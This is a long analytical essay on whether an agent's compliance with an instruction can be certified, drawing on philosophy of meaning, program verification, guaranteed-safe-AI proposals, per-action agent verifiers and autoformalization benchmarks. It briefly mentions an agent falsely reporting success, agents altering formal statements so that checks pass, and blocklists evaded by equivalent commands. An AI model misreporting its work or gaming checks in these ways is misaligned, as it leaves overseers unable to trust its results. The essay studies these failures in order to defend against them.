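If the first premise required a specification or a paraphrase to mean exactly the same as the instruction, certification would fail for a different reason. Nelson Goodman's *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949) argues that no two words have exactly the same meaning. "Unicorn" and "centaur" apply to the same things, namely none, but they differ in meaning. Goodman located the difference in compounds, since "unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture" apply to different things. For two words to have the same meaning, he required all their parallel compounds to apply to the same things as well. No two words P and Q meet this requirement, because Goodman counted the phrase "a P that is not a Q" as a P-description and not as a Q-description. Even "bachelor" and "unmarried man" fail, because of the phrase "a bachelor that is not an unmarried man".

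Critics have doubted that such compounds show anything about meaning. Goodman himself spoke of words as more or less alike in meaning, and as alike enough for a given purpose, which is all that compliance requires. "Delete the test accounts" and "Remove the test accounts" differ in meaning by his standard, but the same deletions satisfy both.

### What each reply leaves to certify

Kripke's sceptical argument starts with the meaning of the plus sign, so it applies to formal languages as much as to ordinary ones. If it showed that nobody can certify what an instruction meant, it would also show that nobody can say what a C program means, and both CompCert's theorem and the manager's message would lose their content. The argument therefore gives no reason to trust a formal specification over an instruction. Kripke himself called the conclusion that no word means anything "incredible and self-defeating",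 but the replies to his argument disagree about what a certificate of compliance would be about.

Account A5, which a contractor created, shows the difference. The manager wrote of "the test accounts *we* created". On Chomsky's view, and on the view that meaning is a basic state of mind, what "we" covered is a fact about the manager. If the manager had only employees in mind, deleting A5 was a mistake, even if no record could have revealed it. As with a scientific claim, evidence could support a certificate of that fact but not prove it, and the main evidence would be the manager's own word. If the manager never thought about contractors, there may be no such fact.

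For Davidson, a certifier would have to find the best interpretation of everything the manager says and does. If the manager's earlier messages regularly used "we" for a team that included the contractor, A5 probably belonged on the list. A third party can examine those messages and dispute the conclusion. For Kripke, the certifier would look instead for agreement among competent speakers. Someone could show the message and the accounts to ten people who know the company and count how many would delete A5. This is the easiest of the three standards to check, but ten colleagues can agree and still be wrong about a manager who uses "we" in an unusual way. The three standards will usually give the same result. Where they might not, a certificate worded only "as the user meant" is incomplete, because two honest checkers could reach opposite results from the same record.

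Charity and agreement also help decide which candidate readings an action has to satisfy. If it had to satisfy every quus-like reading, such as "delete the flagged accounts until noon and keep them afterwards", no action would qualify. A certifier may leave such readings out because no competent speaker would act on them and no sensible interpreter would attribute them to the manager. The sceptic is right that this is not a proof.

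### Ambiguity and vagueness

"Last month" is ambiguous in the ordinary way. The manager probably had one of the two readings in mind, and a short question will usually reveal which. A question can't remove the sceptic's doubt, because the sceptic can raise the same doubt about the words of the answer. Quine distinguished his thesis from the platitude that a sentence has more than one good translation. His rival translations exclude each other, and no question to the speaker would decide between them. Neither argument explains ordinary misunderstandings. The sceptic's doubt, if sound, applies equally to every instruction, including the clearest. Quine's indeterminacy is slighter for sentences closely tied to what people can see, but those sentences can be just as ambiguous as any others. For example, "Wait by the bank" could send someone to a river or to a building, both in plain view.

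Vague words have borderline cases. Quine described how a child learns "red" from examples that cluster around a central shade, and applies the word less readily to colours further from it. Nothing in that process sets a boundary between red and orange. Suppose the manager had asked for "inactive" accounts to be removed. An account unused for three years clearly qualifies, and one used yesterday clearly doesn't. If an account has been idle for seven weeks, the manager may have no opinion on whether it counts until somebody asks.

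In that case, the manager's answer "Let's say sixty days" is a decision about what the instruction requires from then on. With "I meant February", the manager was reporting what they already meant by "last month" when they wrote the message. If the account idle for seven weeks had been deleted the day before the manager answered, neither the sixty-day rule, which forbids the deletion, nor a forty-day rule, which allows it, would show whether the deletion matched what the manager had meant. A certificate that relies on such a decision should therefore record when the manager made it.

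## What a proof against a formal specification covers

Once the manager has answered "I meant February", a programmer can write that answer as an exact condition on database fields, and a program can check whether a piece of code meets it. The usual tool is a program verifier. It needs the code C, a *precondition* P, which describes the situations in which the code may start, and a *postcondition* Q, which describes what has to be true when the code finishes. If the verifier succeeds, it has proved a theorem about every starting state s and every final state s′:

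P(s) ∧ (C turns s into s′) ⟹ Q(s, s′)

### How a verifier works

Consider a program with two steps, which pays money out of an account and charges a fee of 2:

fee := 2; balance := balance − amount − fee

Let P be "amount ≤ balance" and Q be "balance ≥ 0". The verifier works backwards from Q. For the balance to be at least 0 after the second step, balance − amount − fee must be at least 0 before it. The first step sets the fee to 2, so at the start balance − amount − 2 must be at least 0. The verifier then uses a solver, a program that looks for a counterexample or shows that there is none, to check whether amount ≤ balance guarantees that amount + 2 ≤ balance. The solver finds a counterexample: paying 9 plus the fee of 2 from a balance of 10 leaves −1.

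The programmer could make the code refuse such payments, or change the precondition to "amount + 2 ≤ balance". With the new precondition, the proof succeeds with the code unchanged, but the theorem no longer covers the customer who asks for 9 out of 10. There is no logical reason to prefer either repair. At the extreme, any program could be proved correct under a precondition that no input satisfies. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which language models repair real software and prove the repair correct, instructs the models to write preconditions that admit every input the corrected code should handle.

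Because a loop can run any number of times, someone has to supply an *invariant*, a condition that is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves. The theorem also doesn't show that C ever finishes. A program that runs forever has no final state, so it satisfies any postcondition. A full guarantee therefore includes a separate proof that the program ends.

Lahiri compares proof with two weaker methods, testing and runtime checks. Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. Runtime checks cover every run, but detect an error only when it occurs. A proof covers every input that P allows, before the program runs. But it establishes correctness only relative to P and Q. As *claimcheck* (2026) points out, the verifier is not given the request that P and Q were written from.

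### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Suppose the request is to sort a list, and the postcondition requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. One could add that every item in the input must appear in the output. That rules out the empty list, but given 3, 1, 3 a program could still return 1, 3 and lose one of the 3s, or return 1, 2, 3, 3 with an invented 2. A stronger condition excludes both:

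count(v, output) = count(v, input), for every value v

Together with the ordering, this completely determines the output for a list of numbers, but not for a list of customer orders sorted by date. Two orders from the same day can come in either sequence, and a user who had already arranged the list by customer may want to keep that arrangement within each day.

Deletion is more dangerous. On the calendar-month reading, the agent should delete A1, A2 and A5. A programmer might write the postcondition "no February test account remains", but an agent can satisfy that by deleting all six accounts, or by clearing the test flag on A1, A2 and A5 without deleting anything.

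| Condition, added to those above it | What it rules out | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| No February test account remains | Leaving A1, A2 or A5 as they were | Deleting all six accounts |
| Every other account is still there | Deleting A3, A4 or A6 | Clearing the flags on A1, A2 and A5 |
| The accounts that matched before the run are gone | Clearing flags or changing dates | Overwriting Contest Ltd's details |
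| Every other account has the same contents as before | Overwriting them | Deleting Contest Ltd and restoring it from a backup |
| The other accounts stay in place and unchanged throughout the run | Deleting and restoring them | Emailing every customer about the clean-up |

If D is the set of accounts before the run and D′ the set afterwards, the first four conditions amount to one equation:

D′ = D \ {a ∈ D : a has the test flag and a was created in February}

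Most of the added conditions concern what has to stay the same. Computer scientists call these *frame conditions*, and people leave them out because a human colleague would take them for granted. The last row needs a different kind of statement, since a postcondition describes only the end of the run. TLA+, a language for describing systems that change over time, has an "always" operator, which requires a condition to hold now and in every later state. But someone still has to think of the condition, because a verifier doesn't prompt the programmer to add a row about email. Wayne (2026) makes this point against TLA+ enthusiasts in *What TLA+ can and can't check*.

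### Why the first step has no proof

A proof relates one formal object to another. A solver can often settle whether ψ allows every behaviour that φ allows, because both formulas belong to a language with exact rules. No such language defines what the manager would accept, so a proof can't directly show that the manager would accept every behaviour that φ allows. Someone could write ψ to represent what the manager would accept and prove that φ implies ψ, but they would then have to ask whether ψ matches what the manager meant, just as they had to ask about φ.

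Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, agree with Lahiri and with Dai and colleagues that only the user can judge a specification, and they design a system around this. They treat the user's intent as a set U of acceptable programs, but they assume the user cannot read programs. They therefore propose a *formal query language* that has exact rules of meaning but uses phrases close to English, so that the user can read a query and confirm it.

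Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely. In one test, the request was to copy a file from one path to another. In Ansible this can mean copying within the remote machine, from the controlling machine to the remote one, or from the remote machine to the controlling one. The researchers meant copying within the remote machine, but all six language models they asked wrote code only for copying from the controlling machine to the remote one. A formal query names the machines, so the user can see the choice. It leaves out details that the user couldn't judge, such as the fact that the Debian operating system calls the numpy package "python3-numpy". A database supplies those names, so the user also has to trust the database.

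On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures measure the verifier, not how often a user would approve a wrong query. The researchers also expect a query to leave some details open, so that it allows every program in U and some others. Such a query is complete but unsound, so a program that satisfies it may still be wrong. They therefore propose to show the user what a program does beyond the query, such as installing extra software or assigning an owner to a new file. Their evaluation omitted this step and accepted any program that satisfied the query.

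*FlowCheck* (2026) makes a similar trade-off for people who build web applications by prompting a language model. Its specification language is deliberately less expressive than a programmer's and describes only the actions, elements and information flows that a user can see in the application. Users can read the specification they approve, but it can't include conditions about anything they can't see.

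It seems right that no proof can establish a specification's soundness. The stronger claim that "only the user can confirm it" needs some qualification. A colleague who reads the condition and recognises Contest Ltd as a customer has good evidence that the condition is wrong, perhaps better than that of a manager who glances at it and clicks "yes". The user has the authority to decide what earlier facts left open, such as how long an account must be idle before it counts as inactive. But where the manager acts for a company, the company's deletion rules also limit what the manager can approve.

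### The debate of 1979 to 1988

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result. They argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this, so those proofs would not earn the same trust. They added that the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so at some point there must be an informal transition from one to the other.

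Leslie Lamport, who later created TLA+, replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, and that a general election can't decide which. Edsger Dijkstra had already called an earlier version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages".

Proof-checking programs have largely resolved the complaint about readers. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are especially suited to writing proofs, because a small checker will reject any invalid proof they write. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and no mathematician needs to read them all to trust it, but people do have to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in the proof assistant Lean let it accept a bogus proof of the same theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug,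 and running a second, independently written checker would guard against similar ones. Neither measure affects the argument about the informal transition, because even a perfect checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong condition.

Brian Cantwell Smith developed that argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He began with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith distinguished a program's relation to a model of the world from that model's relation to the world itself. A proof of correctness concerns the first relation, and in Smith's view it establishes only that a program and its specification are consistent. If the designers' model leaves out the moon, a proof relative to that model can't reveal the omission. The people who wrote Anthropic's hacking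 tests made the same kind of mistake, since their picture of the exercise didn't include an open internet connection.

James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) accepted that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but argued that a program running on a machine is a physical process, so what it will do has to be established by observation. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous", and accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field's aims. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic, and saw a gap between what specialists knew about verification and how the public saw it. The logician Jon Barwise thought the same problem arose throughout applied mathematics, where a theorem about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate.

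Barwise's answer works better for machines than for intentions. A manufacturer can run millions of tests to see whether a processor behaves as its manual describes, and can correct the manual where the two differ. Nobody can question a manager at that rate, and each new instruction needs a new model of what the manager wants.

The gap that Dobson and Randell described still exists. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the current enthusiasm for verification mainly to AI coding agents, which write code that programmers no longer understand and also make proofs easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the trend but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The Ethereum Foundation examined one announcement of formal verification, for a system called SP1. The proofs covered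 only particular groups of processor instructions. They assumed, among other things, that Lean's core, the step that extracted the system's rules into Lean, and the proof writers' own translation of the official processor description were correct.

### What people no longer have to read

Even with those limits, proof can greatly reduce the work people have to do. HACL* is a library of cryptographic code that Firefox and Linux use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the library's developers verified 245,000 lines of source code, from which a tool generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C, which connect the library to particular machines, had no proof. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More commonly, users found bugs in the unverified connecting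 code, although it made up little more than 1% of the C and assembly.

Bhargavan helped to build HACL* and now works at Cryspen, which maintains a newer library, libcrux. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* followed up the publication of five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Bhargavan replied that the recent bugs in libcrux were in unverified parts, including one in code that Bhargavan had written, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software reported more bugs five days later. Even if Bhargavan's distinction holds up, a customer who had read only the word "verified" could not have known which modules were verified, so a certificate would have to list them.

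Some properties can be specified with very little interpretation of what each user meant. Hardly anyone wants a program to crash while opening a file or to write outside the memory it has reserved, so one condition can serve many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted the tests automatically into formal specifications. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in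 libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within that scope, they guarantee that no input causes a crash, whereas fuzz testing tries only some inputs. They don't guarantee that a library does its job. A library that returned an empty answer for every file would never crash, and would pass unless the test itself checked the answer. For an agent, the nearest equivalents are limits such as "write only in this folder" or "send nothing outside the company", which are easy to state and useful to enforce.

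To certify that the agent also did the task, someone has to read a specification of the task. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, recommends that engineers write, review and refine the specification, and treat the code as output that a model can regenerate and nobody need read line by line. This works well when the specification is much shorter than the code, as with sorting, where two conditions suffice for any program however complicated, but poorly if a language model also writes the specification and nobody reads it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model formalise a software kit and got 16 bug fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but deny that such a run shows whether the code is correct. Proofs have become easier to produce, so the difficulty now lies in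 choosing the specification and the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the history of HACL* supports their view, since errors in its specifications survived until a person noticed them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending proof from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely.

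For the manager's agent, the world model would have to include the side effects of a deletion, such as a customer losing access. The proposal responds to the problem Smith raised by making the world model a separate object that people can inspect and criticise, but this doesn't make the model accurate.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that for threats involving biology or human society, existing models are too rough and data about the starting conditions too hard to collect for a proof to give strong guarantees about what will happen. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues partly addresses this problem, because a world model can represent its own uncertainty. A model that allows for every way a customer might react needn't predict which one will occur. But the more possibilities the model allows, the fewer actions the verifier can prove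 safe, so the approach looks most promising where the possible effects are few and well measured, as in controlling a machine. The safety specification, like any other, still needs a person's judgement.

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. Some supporters now prefer more modest aims. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) was formerly called "Progress in GSAI" (guaranteed safe AI). Its author still liked the 2024 paper, but found it "very scifi", saw more value in uncontroversial work that nobody was doing, and thought the word "guarantee" did not suggest several imperfect layers of defence. The newsletter's new focus was using formal methods to secure AI systems, where a specification can describe software rather than society.

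### Checking an agent's actions one at a time

Nobody can write down in advance everything an agent will do, because its next step depends on what it finds. But a checker can examine each action just before it happens, treating it as a short program with its own precondition and postcondition. If each step's postcondition guarantees the next step's precondition, the steps combine into a verified sequence.

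*RefineAct*, the system by Batole and colleagues, translates instructions into Prolog. A language model then divides the goal into steps with conditions attached and lists patterns that make a command risky. The verifier intercepts each command the agent proposes, compares it with the risky patterns, checks whether earlier steps have established its precondition, and determines whether the user has to confirm it. It can approve the command, approve it with a constraint, send it back for revision or reject it. In tests, agents corrected themselves after 68% of blocked actions. The agent can't declare success until the verifier has checked that the task is complete, which addresses the false report of success in the Replit case.

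Two features of the design limit what an approval guarantees. First, a pattern that blocks one command can miss another that does similar damage. In the researchers' example, the pattern "DROP" stops a command that would remove a database table, but it doesn't match "DELETE FROM users", which would empty the table. Second, the verifier keeps a list of the postconditions that approved actions should have brought about, instead of a full model of the environment. If a backup command failed without reporting an error, "a backup exists" could remain on the list, and the verifier might allow a deletion that depended on it. Inspecting the backup would close that gap, but would require an extra check for every such condition.

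*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* uses Lean to check the conditions on each action. The paper attempts only *computational verification*, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given the system's inputs. It does not attempt *semantic verification*, which would show that an output is right about the world ("this diagnosis is correct"). In a test on an isolated file system, the Lean-checked system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the experimenter injected, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The Lean-checked system blocked none of the legitimate deletions and other legitimate destructive actions in the test. The experimenter had set a target of 95% beforehand, which the system missed because its conditions didn't exclude the remaining attacks. The experimenter could see from the log which conditions needed extending and repair them for those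 attacks, but the log would have had no such entry for an attack that nobody had thought to inject.

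## Checking a formal statement against the sentence behind it

Most people who instruct an agent can't read Lean or Prolog, and language models write formal conditions much faster than specialists can review them. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the review. *Autoformalization* is machine translation from ordinary language into a formal language, and a translation is *faithful* if the formal statement means the same as the original sentence. No proof can establish faithfulness, but a program can collect evidence for it.

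Much of this research uses mathematics, which is a favourable case. Mathematicians write more precisely than managers, and Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already defines many of their terms. Even so, a translator has to supply things that the sentence leaves out. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (The interval from 0 to 1, with its endpoints, is a compact set.) For a function f on a set K, the intended statement is

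K is not empty ⟹ ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

The sentence doesn't mention that K must contain something. A translation that omits this condition is false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. Another faulty translation reverses the order of "there is an x" and "for every y":

K is not empty ⟹ ∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

Now x can depend on y, and choosing x = y makes the statement true of every function. Lean accepts all three versions as well formed, and the trivial one is the easiest to prove.

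### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The most successful was an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which could look up definitions and test its drafts in Lean. It produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements. A translation passed only if GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness, and the agent's translations passed for 57.7% of the statements. Three people reviewed the 67 well-formed translations that had failed, and a majority of the reviewers judged 54 wrong.

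An agent can get rid of a Lean error message by changing what the statement says. Access to these messages raised the share of well-formed translations by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were translations that failed the faithfulness test.

A translation can also go wrong by following the sentence too closely. One textbook sentence states that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent translated this almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions without containing the identity, so the translation is false. Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

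Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the translations from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, although neither translator had any tools. It rejected 54 of their well-formed translations, but a review by two other AI systems found real translation errors in only 4. One of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, which was therefore reviewing some of its own translations. Still, GPT-5.2 certainly made some mistakes, because it gave different grades to the two translations in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

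Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. Suppose a share e of the translations is wrong, and the judge rejects a share f of the faithful ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. The share of rejections that are justified is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If f and m are both 10%, 79% of rejections are justified when 30% of translations are wrong, but only 8% are justified when 1% are wrong. A certificate relies on acceptances, which become more reliable as the error rate falls from 30% to 1%. The share of accepted translations that are wrong drops from 4.5% to 0.1%. This assumes that m stays the same, but if better translators make subtler mistakes, the judge may miss more of them.

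### Translating back into English

The simplest automatic check is to give a language model both the requirement and the formal statement and ask whether they agree. According to *claimcheck*, seeing the requirement biases the model's reading, so that a model told that the task is to sort a list tends to find sorting in the specification whether or not it is there. The tool therefore divides the work between two models. The first receives only the formal statement, with any definitions needed to read it, and describes in plain English what the statement guarantees. The second compares that description with the requirement, decides whether they express the same guarantee, and names any discrepancy.

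In one test, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list. The formal contract defined the result as the input from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. Given 5, 6, 7, a program should return 6, 7, but under the contract it had to return 5, 6. The first model described the result as all the elements except the last, and the second reported that the requirement was about the first element.

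The researchers assembled 3,234 pairs, each matching a requirement with a formal text. In 362 pairs the formal text is a contract in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and in the rest it is a theorem statement in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. They made unfaithful pairs by changing the meaning of one side of a correct pair, for instance by altering a number. All 182 unfaithful Dafny pairs still pass the verifier. A judge could do well on such a test just by noticing signs of editing, so the researchers also rewrote 1,029 formal texts without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation, and these still count as faithful.

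The score is *macro recall*, the average of the share of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%.

| Macro recall (%) | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| *claimcheck* | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

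The hints list harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. The second model in the tool had them too, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Measured against that row, the gain is 4–6 points instead of 8–10.

Most of that gain comes from accepting faithful statements that the single model had rejected. This saves people work, but rejecting unfaithful statements matters more for a certificate. On Dafny, the tool caught 94.5% of the unfaithful pairs, against 92.3% for the single model with hints. On Lean, it caught 88.4%, against 95.9%, so it let through nearly three times as many. Hiding the requirement from the first model does help. When the researchers revealed it, the share of unfaithful pairs that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

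The advantage also shrinks as the judge improves. The researchers tried several judges in a variant of the tool that also shows the judge the formal text. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored up to 27 points higher than in a single plain call. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call, and once it had the hints, the two-step method changed its score by less than a point. The researchers didn't test Gemini in the variant that hides the formal text, which had worked better with another judge, so a small advantage may remain. *claimcheck* also acknowledges evidence against back-translation from an earlier project, Mathesis. That project compared back-translation with direct judging on a model's own translations rather than deliberately damaged ones, and direct judging did clearly better.

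For the manager's message, the back-translation might read "delete every account that has the test flag and was created between 1 and 28 February". A careful judge would notice that "we" is missing, but couldn't tell from the two texts whether the manager meant February or the last 30 days.

### Agreement between two languages

Another natural check is to ask a model for many translations and take the most common one. This fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Dai and colleagues show this with their example of finding where the numbers in a list last fall, which is task 135 in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Write D(i) for "the number at position i is smaller than the one before it". A correct specification of the answer r, which is −1 if the numbers never fall, is

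(D(r), and D(i) for no i > r) or (r = −1, and D(i) for no i)

Of 30 samples from one model, 5 were equivalent to the correct specification. Another 8 were equivalent to a wrong one that accepts −1 for every list, as if the last condition were missing. A vote would therefore select the wrong specification, and more samples would probably not change the result.

Dai and colleagues try to make the model work out the specification twice, in ways that don't lead to the same mistake:

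1. The model writes ten specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts them into fragments and uses the fragments to build two small languages. Each language can express all ten specifications, but it puts them together differently.
3. The model translates the requirement ten times into each language.
4. A solver compares the results. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

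For the formula "if p then q", one language might supply the fragments "if p then …" and "q", and the other "if … then …", "p" and "q". The formula has two parts in the first language and three in the second, so the model can't get from one version to the other by keeping the structure and swapping words. The researchers call such languages *contrapuntal*, after melodies that differ but fit together. In the task about falling numbers, both languages included a fragment that restricts when −1 is allowed, and the model wrote correct specifications that matched.

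The researchers tested whether accepted specifications allowed the right outputs and excluded the outputs of faulty programs. Compared with the best alternative, the method increased the share that did both by a relative 12.0% on HumanEval+, an extended version of those exercises, and by a relative 42.9% on the harder LiveCodeBench. Among accepted specifications that allowed the right outputs, those from this method caught 98.6% of the faulty programs on HumanEval+, where the best alternative's caught 92.8%. On LiveCodeBench the gap was wider, at 96.2% against 78.3%.

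The method often accepts no specification. It accepted one for 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepted one for 73.3% and 48.8%. This caution was mostly justified, since the model's first samples included a correct specification for only 39.2% and 13.0% of the tasks. A certification system could reasonably leave the other tasks to a person.

More worryingly, many accepted specifications were still wrong. Depending on the model, 52% to 81% of them passed the tests on HumanEval+ and 50% to 69% on LiveCodeBench, even though the researchers made some allowance for checks that the solver could not finish. The same model writes the specifications in both languages, and they come from the same ten samples. When two HumanEval+ specifications in different languages were both wrong, they were equivalent 21.9% of the time, compared with 25.2% for two in the same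 language. A valid proof of equivalence therefore doesn't show that either specification is correct, because the model can make the same mistake in both languages.

Disagreement among specifications may be more useful than agreement. Another HumanEval task is to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't specify the answer when the first word is empty. In ordinary logic, the most common specification (13 samples) required "true" in that case, and only 2 samples required "false". In one of the two special languages, 8 of 10 samples required "false", while in the other all 10 required "true". Voting would have hidden a question that only the user can answer. The method could still hide such a question if the model used the same reading in both languages. If it interpreted "last month" as February each time, a manager who meant the last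 30 days would never learn that the phrase had been ambiguous.

### Comparing what statements imply

Mohammad and Sheikh go further and describe their method as certifying faithfulness. If a translation means the same as a sentence, the same consequences should follow from both, and the same assumptions should be enough to establish both. Their method, provability fingerprinting, tests this on a sample:

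1. A program damages the sentence in a known way, for example by dropping a condition.
2. A language model writes *probes*, which are further statements that should follow from the original sentence but not from the damaged one, or the reverse.
3. A model translates the probes into Lean.
4. Lean spends up to 30 seconds on each probe, trying to settle how it is logically related to the translation under test.
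5. A score measures how well the results match the predictions. A high score leads to acceptance, a middling one to human review and a low one to rejection.

On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs, the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful translations while wrongly flagging 3.0% of faithful ones. A language model that judged the texts directly caught 63.3% at the same rate of false alarms. The benchmark's errors are the kinds the probes target, which favours the method. But on 384 translations a model had produced in the ordinary way, the method's verdicts agreed with those of experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

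The certificate itself is weaker than these results. Suppose that each probe has a probability of at least α of revealing the error. The probability that k independent probes all miss it is then at most δ = e^(−αk). Lean may also fail to find an existing proof in time, with probability η for each probe. Adding the chances of failure together, Mohammad and Sheikh conclude that the method detects the error with a probability of at least

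1 − δ − kη

They used k = 32 probes and measured η at about 0.07, so kη is 2.24 and the bound is below −1.2. A probability is never below zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. Adding probes makes δ smaller but kη larger. For errors that put "every" and "there is" in the wrong order, where α is about 0.62, the bound is highest with four probes, at only 64%.

A better calculation assumes that Lean's failures are independent of whether a probe would reveal the error. The probability that all k probes miss the error is then at most (1 − α(1 − η))^k. With 32 probes, this is below 1 in 10,000 even for the hardest kind of error, where a translation uses the wrong type of mathematical object and α is about 0.31. In the tests, however, the method caught only 66% of those errors. One likely reason is that α is an average, so some translations may have errors that no probe reveals. The rejection threshold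 may also allow a translation to pass despite one failed probe.

Provability is a doubtful measure of meaning. In Lean, as in ordinary mathematics, a statement that has a proof follows from any assumption, so any two theorems imply each other. The theorem about maxima and its trivial variant both have proofs, so a perfect prover would find that they have the same consequences. The method can distinguish two theorems only when Lean runs out of time. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to remove most of the remaining errors, but when both statements are theorems, a stronger prover would remove the only difference the method can detect. The method is better suited to false translations, such as the one that fails to account for the empty set.

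The check can also miss false statements. One sentence in the study concerns maps between groups, which are sets with an operation, such as addition, that can always be undone. If such a map respects the operation and sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, it never sends two elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, where undoing may be impossible, and this made the statement false. For example, take the whole numbers from 0 upwards under addition, send 0 to 0 and every other number to 1, and combine the results by taking the larger. This map respects the operation and sends only 0 to 0, yet it sends both 1 and 2 to 1. All the probes still gave the expected results, and Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention. A separate comparison of the types of object involved did flag the change.

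Finally, the probes depend on a language model's interpretation of the sentence, so any error in that interpretation will carry over into the predictions. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the method to decide which statements experts should review first, not to replace the experts.

### Verdicts without the context

A judge can correctly call a translation unfaithful without finding everything wrong with it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark that tests judges phrase by phrase. Four experts compared 460 mathematical statements with their Lean translations. They drew 4,982 links, each of which either connects corresponding phrases or marks a phrase with no counterpart, and labelled each link faithful or unfaithful.

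One item in ProofNet, an established benchmark, translates a textbook's statement about vector spaces. The textbook's author had specified earlier that the results cover both real and complex numbers, but the translation covers only complex numbers. Experts released the translation as correct, and other experts later corrected it. A reader who sees the statement without the earlier page can't tell that the translation leaves out the real numbers.

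The best model, GPT-6 Astra, gave the right overall verdict about 93% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Repairing only the defects it reported would often leave the translation unfaithful.

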